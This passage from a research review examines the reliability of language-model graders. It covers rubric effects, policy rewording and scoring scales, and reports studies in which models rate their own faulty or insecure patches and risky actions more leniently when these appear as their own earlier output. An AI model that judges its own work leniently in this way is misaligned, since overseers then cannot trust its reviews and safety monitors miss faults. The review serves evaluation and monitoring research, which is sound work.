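The grader's small size also limits the finding. Qwen2.5-7B has about seven billion parameters and is a weak grader by current standards, as another of their experiments shows. They kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral write one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. Over 493 pairs, Qwen passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. Mistral may have written some of them badly, but a grader that separates good from bad answers so poorly will often miss a reversed criterion, however much it relies on the rubric. The result is a reason to be cautious about small graders, but it isn't evidence that larger ones ignore their criteria.

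Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. They see this as a sign that the rubric's phrasing influences the grade independently of the answer, but they acknowledge that some criteria may just be harder to meet. If a criterion demands a detail that most answers leave out, anyone could predict a fail without reading the answer, even if the grader were perfect.

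### Rubrics that supply missing criteria

A rubric can change verdicts dramatically when it contains something that the grader would not have thought of. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, assembled 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human preference. Annotators who hadn't seen the answers wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each instruction. Seven models then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human rubric. Four of them show the range of accuracies, in per cent:

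| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All seven graders scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Scores without a rubric are low, sometimes below the 50% expected from guessing, because the benchmark is weighted towards difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

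In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires an answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so the model chose an answer that assumed a 3% rate over one that asked for the rate. Across five ways of generating rubrics, the models recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched none of the human ones. Extra computation didn't help. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four. But increasing the number of human criteria from two to eight raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

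The contrast with Murugadoss and colleagues is understandable, because a word such as "fluency" already conveys most of what a fluency rubric contains, whereas nothing in the savings question says that a good answer should decline to calculate. Much of the gain on RubricBench comes from giving the grader information missing from the question, as it does when a grader receives a reference answer. The human rubrics also point towards the answer that people preferred. The experiment therefore shows that graders can use good criteria, but not that they would follow equally clear criteria they disagreed with.

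*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer graders. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 61.1% of the time without a rubric and 60.3% with a rubric it wrote itself. Sun and colleagues then had a model use about 36,600 human comparisons of answers to extract criteria that separated good answers from slightly worse ones. They trained a small program to pick and weight six of these criteria for each new instruction. With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8%, against 83.1% with the human rubrics and 59.0% with its own. People therefore don't have to write every rubric by hand. However, the human comparisons came from HelpSteer3, which is also a source of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping texts, but the learned criteria may still reflect the habits of the same annotators.

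### Rewording the same policy

To measure harmful sensitivity, an experimenter must change the wording of a rubric and nothing else, and must also allow for the ordinary variation between repeated runs. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did both. Their graders read records of what AI agents had done and labelled them safe or unsafe. The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways that should not matter: they rearranged the grammar, substituted synonyms, or moved the exceptions from within the rules to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the force, scope, exceptions and other elements of the policy. The measure is the excess flip rate:

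$$\Delta = P(\text{verdict changes after a rewrite}) - P(\text{verdict changes on a repeat})$$

They also switched between a strict and a lenient policy, which should change verdicts.

| Grader | Changes on a repeat | Excess changes after equivalent rewrites | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
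| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 (9.1%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (6.4%). In one case, an agent had refused a clearly illegal request, and the verdict changed when an irrelevant exception moved to the front of the policy. Switching to the lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, while no single equivalent rewrite changed more than about 10% beyond the repeat rate. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that graders respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. Still, changing a few per cent of verdicts can decide a close comparison between two agents.

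GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five, showed no excess changes. Weng and colleagues call it fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts occurred on clear-cut cases after an equivalent rewrite. But ordinary repeat variation would produce about the same share. Three of the five rewrites in that analysis were equivalent, and about half of the cases were clear-cut by design, so roughly 30% of changes would land in this category if they fell at random.

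Nearly all the verdicts that changed between the strict and the lenient policy went from unsafe to safe, as they should. They may not have been the right ones to change, since a grader that called everything unsafe under the strict policy and safe under the lenient one would also change verdicts only in that direction. The test cases came from a sample in which human labels differed between a strict and a lenient reading for half of the cases. If the test cases had the same mix, about 50% of verdicts should have changed, so DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few.

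These graders look much easier to steer than those of Alloula and colleagues, but the kinds of change differed. A lenient policy relaxes familiar rules, and the models were probably trained on both strict and lenient versions. Policy A instead counts any mention of self-harm as safe, which contradicts most of what the models have learned.

### One total or a verdict on each criterion

A rubric with several criteria leaves open whether the grader should give one total, a score for each trait, or a series of checklist verdicts for a program to combine. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, compared published methods of each kind on essays, summaries and descriptions of data. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With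 GPT-4o as the grader, the results were:

| Texts graded | One total | Score per trait | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.443 | 0.494 | 0.447 |
| Summaries | 0.167 | 0.088 | 0.328 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.284 | 0.318 | 0.206 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.619 |

Across the 16 pairings of four datasets with four graders, scoring by trait was the best of these three methods in eight, the checklist in five and the single total in three. Splitting the grade usually helped, but the better way to split it depended on the texts. The methods also used different prompts and procedures, which could also have affected the results.

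Splitting a grade into parts creates the problem of how to combine them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an instruction required a real quarterback from the National Football League and a screenplay format. The grader noted that both answers failed the first requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. In another case, it noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but preferred that answer for its better explanation. In both cases, the grader judged the individual criteria correctly but treated an essential requirement as one point among several.

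### More score levels

A scale with more levels could in principle record finer differences. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had GPT-5.4 score 30,000 outputs from ten versions of the Qwen3 and Olmo3 models for signs that the model knew it was being tested. GPT-5.4 scored every output twice, once from 0 to 3 and once from 0 to 100.

For the Olmo3 models given further training after the basic stage, 57–67% of outputs scored above zero with the 0–100 prompt, compared with 3–6% with the 0–3 prompt. For the Qwen3 models, about 95% of outputs or more scored zero with each prompt, but the outputs scored above zero were rarely the same ones. With Qwen3-8B, the two prompts agreed on whether the score was above zero for 92.3% of outputs, while random scoring with the same shares of zeros would give about 91.8% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects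 for this chance agreement, was at most 0.09 for every model.

The criteria changed along with the number of levels, so these differences can't be attributed to the number of levels alone. The 0–3 rubric defined every score, required the grader to choose the lower one when uncertain, and excluded careful reasoning that had no link to being tested. The 0–100 prompt defined only the two ends of the scale. For the top score, the 0–3 rubric required the model to change its answer because it thought it was being watched, while the 0–100 prompt required only explicit awareness.

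In one output, Qwen3-8B played a supermarket manager and reasoned about how to follow the boss's instructions. The output never mentioned a test, and GPT-5.4 gave it 0 on the short scale and 95 on the long one. Heidari and colleagues attribute such cases to the looser criteria, but acknowledge that they never varied one factor at a time.

The longer scale did not produce finer grades either. Most of GPT-5.4's scores were 0 or close to 98, so it used the 101 levels almost like a Yes/No scale. A grader may not use the added levels, especially when the prompt doesn't define the middle of the scale.

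A model can also use a scale differently from people even when it ranks answers similarly. Hong and colleagues corrected for this by fitting GPT-4o mini's total scores to human scores on 200 essays. Its agreement with human scores on other argumentative essays rose from 0.458 to 0.541, with no change to the rubric or the model. Some of the original disagreement was therefore about where the boundaries between scores lay, not about which essays were better.

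### Role sentences and other additions

Many grading prompts begin with a role sentence, such as "you are an impartial evaluator". This sentence adds no criterion, so ideally it would not affect the grade. But "you are a strict examiner" also sets a threshold, so whoever wrote the prompt may have wanted the grades to change.

Evidence on role sentences is indirect. Weng and colleagues added version numbers, evaluator IDs and notes about audits to a policy without altering its rules. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 10.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. These figures include variation between repeated runs, which was 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini in the main experiment, so the additions may account for only about four points of its 10.5%. But most of the changes were from safe to unsafe, and random variation wouldn't be expected to favour that direction. The researchers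 suggest that the official-looking details made the policy seem stricter. A role sentence might shift a grader's threshold in the same way, although they didn't test one.

Alloula and colleagues reworded their whole grading prompt three times, keeping the definitions and the answer format, and found that most graders' accuracy hardly changed. This is reassuring evidence about average performance but weaker evidence about individual grades. If a new wording corrects five grades in a hundred and makes five others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though ten grades have changed.

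## Grading its own answer in the same conversation

Signs of who wrote an answer may affect its grade, even when the rubric and the answer stay the same. The prompt can state the author ("you wrote this"). The answer's place in the conversation can also suggest the author, because text in an earlier assistant turn looks like the model's own output, while text in a user turn could come from anyone. Style can suggest the author too, because a model usually assigns higher probability to its own phrasing than to another writer's.

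*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) showed that a reply's place in the conversation and its style have separate effects on a model's predictions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processed replies to 20 prompts, some its own and some from four other models. The researchers measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Entropy was lower for Llama's own replies than for the others, wherever they appeared in the conversation, and it fell further when the replies were in the assistant's turn. The version of Llama without chat training showed no such gap for its own text. The experiment didn't involve grading, so it can't show whether place or style changes the grade a model gives.

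### Three ways to ask for the same grade

Khullar and colleagues measured the effect on grades. They define self-attribution bias as rating the same text more favourably when the conversation presents it as the grader's own earlier output. In their main test, models wrote patches (changes to code) for real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, then rated the patches for correctness. The benchmark's tests determined which patches worked. The researchers chose bugs that an older model, Llama 70B, had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. They count ten models in the study but list eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

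The rubric ran from 1, for a patch that is fundamentally wrong, to 10, for one that should pass every test. Only the format of the request changed:

- Fresh context: a new conversation opens with a user message that contains the bug report and "a proposed code patch", and asks for a rating.
- Previous turn: the patch stands in an earlier assistant turn, and the next user message asks the model to rate "the above patch".
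- Same turn: one user message asks the model to write a patch and then rate "your patch", and the model does both in a single reply.

Khullar and colleagues also varied whether the grader or another model had written the patch. To test another model's patch in the previous-turn format, they inserted it into the conversation as if the grader had produced it. Testing both kinds of patch in each format separates the effect of the request from the effect of grading one's own work. The table shows how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones, measured by AUROC.

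| Author of the patch | Fresh context | Previous turn | Same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Another model | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In a fresh context, a faulty patch would outscore a working one in about 1 comparison in 100. When the model rated the patch in the same reply, this rose to about 11 in 100. AUROC fell because the ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones. Adding a point to every rating would have left it unchanged, since the patches would stay in the same order. Working patches can get high ratings in any format, so the bias mainly makes it harder for a review to catch faulty ones.

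The two rows of the table may come from different graders. Khullar and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader in the text, but according to their figure caption, GPT-5 rates its own patches in the first row and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches in the second. If the caption is right, some of the difference between the rows could come from the change of grader. This wouldn't affect the drop from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89, because the grader and the author are the same throughout the first row. Khullar and colleagues also explain why they omit same-turn results for other models' text, yet they report the 0.99 for that case.

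A larger comparison gives better evidence about the effect of authorship. Each model rated its own patches and those of the other models, both in a fresh context and when the patch appeared in the model's own previous turn. The previous-turn setting generally raised ratings most when a model rated its own patch. If the wording of that setting alone raised scores, it should have raised them about as much for other models' patches.

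The shifts were sometimes large enough to reverse a decision. In one test, a grader was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch was presented as its own work. When Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents by email, it sometimes gave 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and 0 when the conversation presented the disclosure as its own act. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

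Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use to reason before it rated insecure code. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, though it did in some cases. They suggest the bias weakened in those cases because a long stretch of new text makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

### Why tests on other models' answers miss the effect

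Developers often check a grader on a fixed set of answers written by other models or people. In such a test, the previous-turn format looks harmless, with an AUROC of 0.99. Suppose a developer approves patches that score at least 7, because hardly any faulty patches did in the test. If the grader rates its own faulty patches two points higher, those that would have scored 5 or 6 also pass.

Putting another model's answer in the assistant's turn does not fully imitate a model grading its own answer, because the style can still reveal that the answer came from elsewhere. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that mismatched style is the main influence on whether a model disowns text inserted into its earlier turns.

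A fixed set of essays can even suggest the opposite bias, that most models judge their own work too strictly. Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written, with and without a format that presented the essays as the rater's own. With that format, three models were more lenient, by up to 0.74 points, and seven were harsher, including Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points.

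The bias also appeared in a set of 200 computer-use situations, such as replies to scam emails, where the model rated actions it hadn't produced. A test on material from other sources can therefore detect the bias in some tasks, but finding none doesn't rule it out.

### What a statement of authorship adds

Khullar and colleagues also tested the effect of explicitly telling graders who wrote an insecure patch. In a fresh context, they told each grader that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each grader's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10 across these conditions. Placing the patch in the grader's own turn changed the ratings much more.

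In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that labels affect how models grade. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a shared pool of 200 sentences, then scored one another's sets. The models wrote no new text, so style could not reveal which model had chosen a set. The researchers paired sets that a grader had scored about equally without labels, then labelled each one "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely.

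All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label. The average was about 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 under the other label. Who had really chosen the set hardly mattered. The "own" label raised scores above the unlabelled ones and the other label lowered them, so part of the gap is a penalty for other models' work.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The 0.4-point gap in Chae and colleagues' study is about 7% of the range from lowest to highest score, and half a point out of 10 is about 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of a statement small because placement had a much larger effect in their experiment. The quality of a set of story elements is also more subjective than the security of a patch, which leaves more room for a label to sway the score.

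When a label names a model, the model's reputation also affects the score. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who had written the text. Gemini, for example, scored text much higher when it was labelled as Claude's. The effect can also depend on the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that Claude scored one text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label credited a rival. A test of whether a model favours itself should therefore avoid brand names, as Chae and colleagues did.

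A statement can also cancel the effect that seeing its own answer has on a model. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to pick a city's latitude from two options. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid its first answer and in 13.1% when the prompt showed it. When the prompt showed the answer but gave no advice, the model never changed its answer, and its confidence was about 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had received no new information.

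When the prompt instead attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it in 33.2% of cases, about as often as when the answer was hidden. The experiment measured changes to answers rather than grades, and the questions had only two options. Still, the result suggests that saying "another model wrote this" may considerably affect how a model treats an answer that would otherwise look like its own, even if saying "you wrote this" has little effect when the answer is in a user's message.

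### Preferring its own answer to another's

Self-attribution bias concerns one text presented in two ways, whereas self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answer over someone else's. Self-preference can occur in a fresh context with no authorship labels, and it may be justified, since the model's own answer may be better.

In a study of news summaries, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Later researchers asked how much of this favouritism is undeserved. Stronger models show more self-preference, but according to Chae and colleagues' summary, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) argues that much of this reflects better answers.

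Knowing which answer is better doesn't fully solve the problem. A grader that answered a question wrongly may be unable to tell right from wrong answers to it, and will then pick its own wrong answer about half the time by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by swapping in another model's wrong answer to the same question. Each comparison sets a worse answer against the same better one from a reference model. Their measure is the average, over questions, of

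$$\text{excess} = P(\text{grader picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{grader picks another model's worse answer})$$

If the grader is merely guessing, the two probabilities should be similar and the excess near zero.

| Grader and task | Probability of preferring its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
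| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, short news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

On average, the correction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. No self-preference remained in the repeat of the 2024 experiment, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to favour their own inferior summary than another model's. However, the average appears to include reductions of more than 100% from graders like these, which offset the results of graders that clearly favoured themselves. Larger Qwen models still showed a substantial self-preference on several tasks. The summary results also depend on GPT-5's judgment of which summary was better.

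Chae and colleagues' unlabelled scores show a similar pattern. Seven of the ten graders gave their own sets of story elements a higher average score than the others' sets. After the researchers allowed for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each grader, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two graders whose scores varied little, with at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion falling on two adjacent scores. The researchers designed the experiment to exclude style, so it can't show whether a familiar style earns higher grades in ordinary text.

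Studies without such controls should not settle the matter either way. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight graders of medical answers ranked their own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by 1.22 places on average. Comparing a grader with the panel helps account for the quality of the answers, but a model that favors a certain treatment will recommend it and also rank highly any other answer that recommends it. How often a grader's own answer wins is even less informative. Of the eight models, Terra had the most negative bias when scoring its own answers, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

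### Leaving its own error uncorrected

A model can also fail to correct a mistake in its own turn without ever giving it a good grade. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the inserted answer is 3. When the error stood in the user's message, the model corrected it. When it stood in the model's own reply, the model simply ended its turn. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

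$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

The blind spot is the proportion by which a model's recovery rate drops when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 90.6% of errors in the user's turn and 46.2% in its own has a blind spot of 0.49. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 0.645. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "Wait" doesn't indicate what is wrong, so the models must already have been able to correct many of the errors.

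Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary instruction datasets, which rarely contain words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Reasoning models, whose training data contain many such words, had a small or negative blind spot. Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't reliably remove self-attribution bias. Both findings can be true, because a reasoning model may have learned to correct itself while working towards an answer but still rate the finished answer too highly.

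The blind spot also appeared with errors the models had not made, whereas self-attribution bias in coding was much weaker on other models' patches. One possible reason is that Tsui never asked the models to check the answers. A wrong answer from a user prompts the model to respond, but little prompts a model to continue after it has just stated an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the role label from that of the turn's position, and limits the claim to the role of the text in the conversation.

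### Moving the answer to a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the answer into a new conversation and asking for the grade there, so that the answer's position no longer signals that the model wrote it. This format had the highest AUROC in their coding test. It takes some extra computation because the model can't reuse its earlier processing of the conversation, as it could with a follow-up question.

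*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to test the remedy on reviews that look for errors. The model produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The table gives F1 scores for finding them.

| Review | Material in the context | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished piece | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
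| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the piece | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review there. Song left out one of the three runs of the single review because its records were unreliable. With that run included, the difference would have been significant. The reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in fresh sessions were in English, which could have affected the scores in either direction. The errors were also planted, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes. The experiment may therefore understate the benefit of a fresh context, for the same reason that tests on other models' answers miss the bias.

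Even in a new conversation, the model found only 27% of the planted errors. Starting over doesn't give the grader knowledge it lacks, and the answer is still in the model's own familiar style. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

A fresh context can also remove evidence the grader needs, such as the retrieved passages in the example about adding a second floor to a house. If the original conversation contains such evidence, the new prompt has to include it along with the answer.

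## What differs inside the network

Rewording a policy or moving an answer to a new conversation can change a grade even though the weights stay the same. For each new text, some of the operations defined by the weights calculate how much each earlier token will influence the next prediction. The same network can therefore perform different computations for a grading prompt and an answering prompt.

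Today's language models are mostly transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and each layer adds to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write a token's hidden state after layer ℓ as

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ comes from a small network that processes each token separately, and each $a_{\ell j}$ comes from an attention head. Attention heads move information between tokens. In simplified form, a head's output for the token at position i is

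$$a_i = \sum_{k \le i} \alpha_{ik}\, W\mathbf{h}_k, \qquad \sum_{k \le i} \alpha_{ik} = 1$$

Training fixes the matrix W but not the attention weight $\alpha_{ik}$, which is the share of the head's attention that goes from token i to token k. The head calculates this weight from the two tokens' hidden states, so it changes with the text. The last token's hidden state after the top layer determines the probabilities for the next token. With a plain answering prompt, that state can depend only on the question. With a grading prompt that ends in "Verdict:", it can also depend on the candidate answer and the rubric.

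A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. If a model computes the right answer in a high layer, a comparison in a lower layer can't use that answer.

### Vectors that select a task

In 2023, two groups showed that a single vector can carry much of the information in a prompt about its task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and copied the hidden state of the final arrow at a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's hidden state with the copied one. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the copied state, they reached only 10–20%.

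The copied state could override the prompt. When the prompt's examples turned verbs into the past tense but the copied state came from a task that used "-ing" forms, LLaMA produced the "-ing" form with 95% accuracy.

Todd and colleagues traced the task to particular attention heads. They gave models examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on proper examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, an early open model with 448 heads, they summed the average outputs of the ten most influential heads and called the result a function vector. Adding it to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks, such as naming antonyms and capital cities, from 5.5% to 57.5%. For Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that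 they trigger a later computation and don't contain the answer.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared worked examples with written instructions for the same tasks. They identified the 20 most influential attention heads for each kind of prompt, and the two sets shared only four heads in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. If a study comparing answering and grading gives worked examples in only one role, the model may therefore use different heads because of the prompt format rather than the role.

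*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that these vectors tend to work only when they are taken from key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. In its tests, function vectors also failed to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers another way to find the relevant heads, which is to rank them by how much their output on a task differs from their average output on ordinary text. Most of the tasks in this research are short mappings, such as country to capital. The results show that a prompt can determine which computation a model performs, but they don't identify the computation that a grading prompt produces.

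### Comparing numbers before adding them

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for that computation in four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They wrote eight templates for short addition problems with worked solutions. A solution might state that 5 + 8 = 13 and conclude that Jane has 13 apples. The model then had to supply the next word, which would call the solution valid or invalid. Some solutions had an error in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples") and others in the conclusion ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples").

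Each faulty solution had a matching correct one, and a model passed only if it judged both correctly. Qwen-2.5-1.5B passed about 60% of these pairs and its mathematical version about 99%, where a coin toss for each verdict would pass 25%. To find which parts of a network produced the verdict, the researchers built on a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a faulty solution that it calls invalid, and save the output of every component.
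2. Run it on the matching correct solution, which it calls valid.
3. Run it on the correct solution again, but replace one component's output with the saved one.

If the verdict moves towards "invalid", the component helps to cause that verdict. Repeating this for every connection between components would take too long, so Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each component would alter the verdict. They then looked for the smallest set of connections, called a circuit, that reproduced the model's behaviour almost completely. The circuits had 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, and many were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number.

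The circuits contained what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. One of them, in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, links the digits of the conclusion to the digits of the stated sum. It gives high attention to both digits when the two numbers match, but only to the first when they differ. All the sums and errors lay between 10 and 19, so the first digit was always 1 and only the second could differ.

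A model that relies on such heads should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four models had great difficulty with these solutions, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B passed only 12.4% of the pairs. Yet every model predicted the right sum 100% of the time when completing the equation, so the models could add but didn't use the result to check the solution.

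Bertolazzi and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six consistency heads with their outputs on a text in which only the sum was wrong. This made Qwen-2.5-1.5B reject many of the solutions with the repeated error. The replacement inserted the signal for two different numbers into a text where the numbers were the same, without helping the model do the arithmetic. The result is therefore evidence that these heads influence the verdict, but not that they can detect a wrong sum.

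The order of the layers suggests why the models didn't use their own result. The circuits for adding the numbers lay mainly in higher layers than the circuits for checking them. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct sum from hidden states. It succeeded only in the higher layers, so the correct sum wasn't yet available in a form the probe could use when the consistency heads compared the numbers.

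In a final test, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the model is about to predict the second, so its high layers probably encode the correct second digit. Adding the hidden state makes this information available to the layers that do the checking. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81%, presumably percentage points, since the researchers say the change effectively closed the gap. Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall markedly.

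This intervention is stronger evidence than the circuit search, because the search used only errors that made two numbers disagree, and comparing the numbers was enough to catch every one. The search was therefore likely to find heads that compare numbers, whether or not the models had other ways to check. The gradient method is also an approximation and can miss parts of a circuit.

### Less attention to the passage

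In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) tested two models on reading comprehension, where the prompt contains all the necessary facts. The models answered questions about a passage and then graded their own answers with the passage still available. The four benchmarks were SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that can't be answered from the passage; DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic; and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. This design largely prevents grading errors caused by not knowing a relevant fact, although the models could still misread the passage.

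The models answered more accurately than they graded on three of the four benchmarks, all except MuSiQue. If both accuracies cover the same answers, the models would have graded better on those three by approving every answer, as in some of the earlier trivia tests. MuSiQue questions can require chains of up to four facts, and if the models answered more of them wrongly, approving every answer would have scored lower there. The exception may therefore be due to the number of wrong answers rather than to checking being easier when questions are hard.

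Bandyopadhyay also found that the models gave the passage three to five times less attention when grading than when answering, and gave very little to the candidate answer. Bandyopadhyay attributes the weaker grading to this. That is plausible, since a grader that makes little use of the passage will miss contradictions with it, but attention weights alone can't establish the cause.

Attention to the passage is hard to compare between the two roles, partly because they need the passage for different things. The answer to a SQuAD question is usually a phrase from the passage, and copying a phrase requires attention to its tokens. A Yes/No verdict requires no copying, so the grader could attend less to the passage even if it checked the answer thoroughly. A grading prompt also contains more text. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so any attention to the instructions or the answer leaves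 less for the passage.

Information can also reach the verdict indirectly. In Hendel and colleagues' experiment, the hidden state of one arrow carried the content of all the examples before it. Similarly, tokens late in a grading prompt may already contain a comparison of the answer with the passage, and the verdict could depend on that comparison without much direct attention to either text. A head can also take important information from a token it gives little attention, because the size of the effect depends on both the attention weight and what the head passes on, $W\mathbf{h}_k$ in the formula.

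Changing the text would be a more direct test. If an edit to the passage makes a correct answer wrong and the verdict stays the same, the grader has failed to use the passage, whatever its attention weights. Similarly, a grader that ignored the candidate answer would approve right and wrong answers to the same question equally often. Bertolazzi and colleagues also started with an attention pattern, but then changed the heads' outputs to see whether the verdict depended on them.

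Bandyopadhyay's training experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. After training on answering, the models accepted too many answers when they graded. After training on grading, they answered less accurately. These results show that training one role can change the other, but each run trained only one role, so they aren't evidence about training both together. Bandyopadhyay says the results confirm that the difference between the roles isn't an artefact of training, but the developers' original training could have created the difference that later training failed to remove.

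### Correctness in the hidden states

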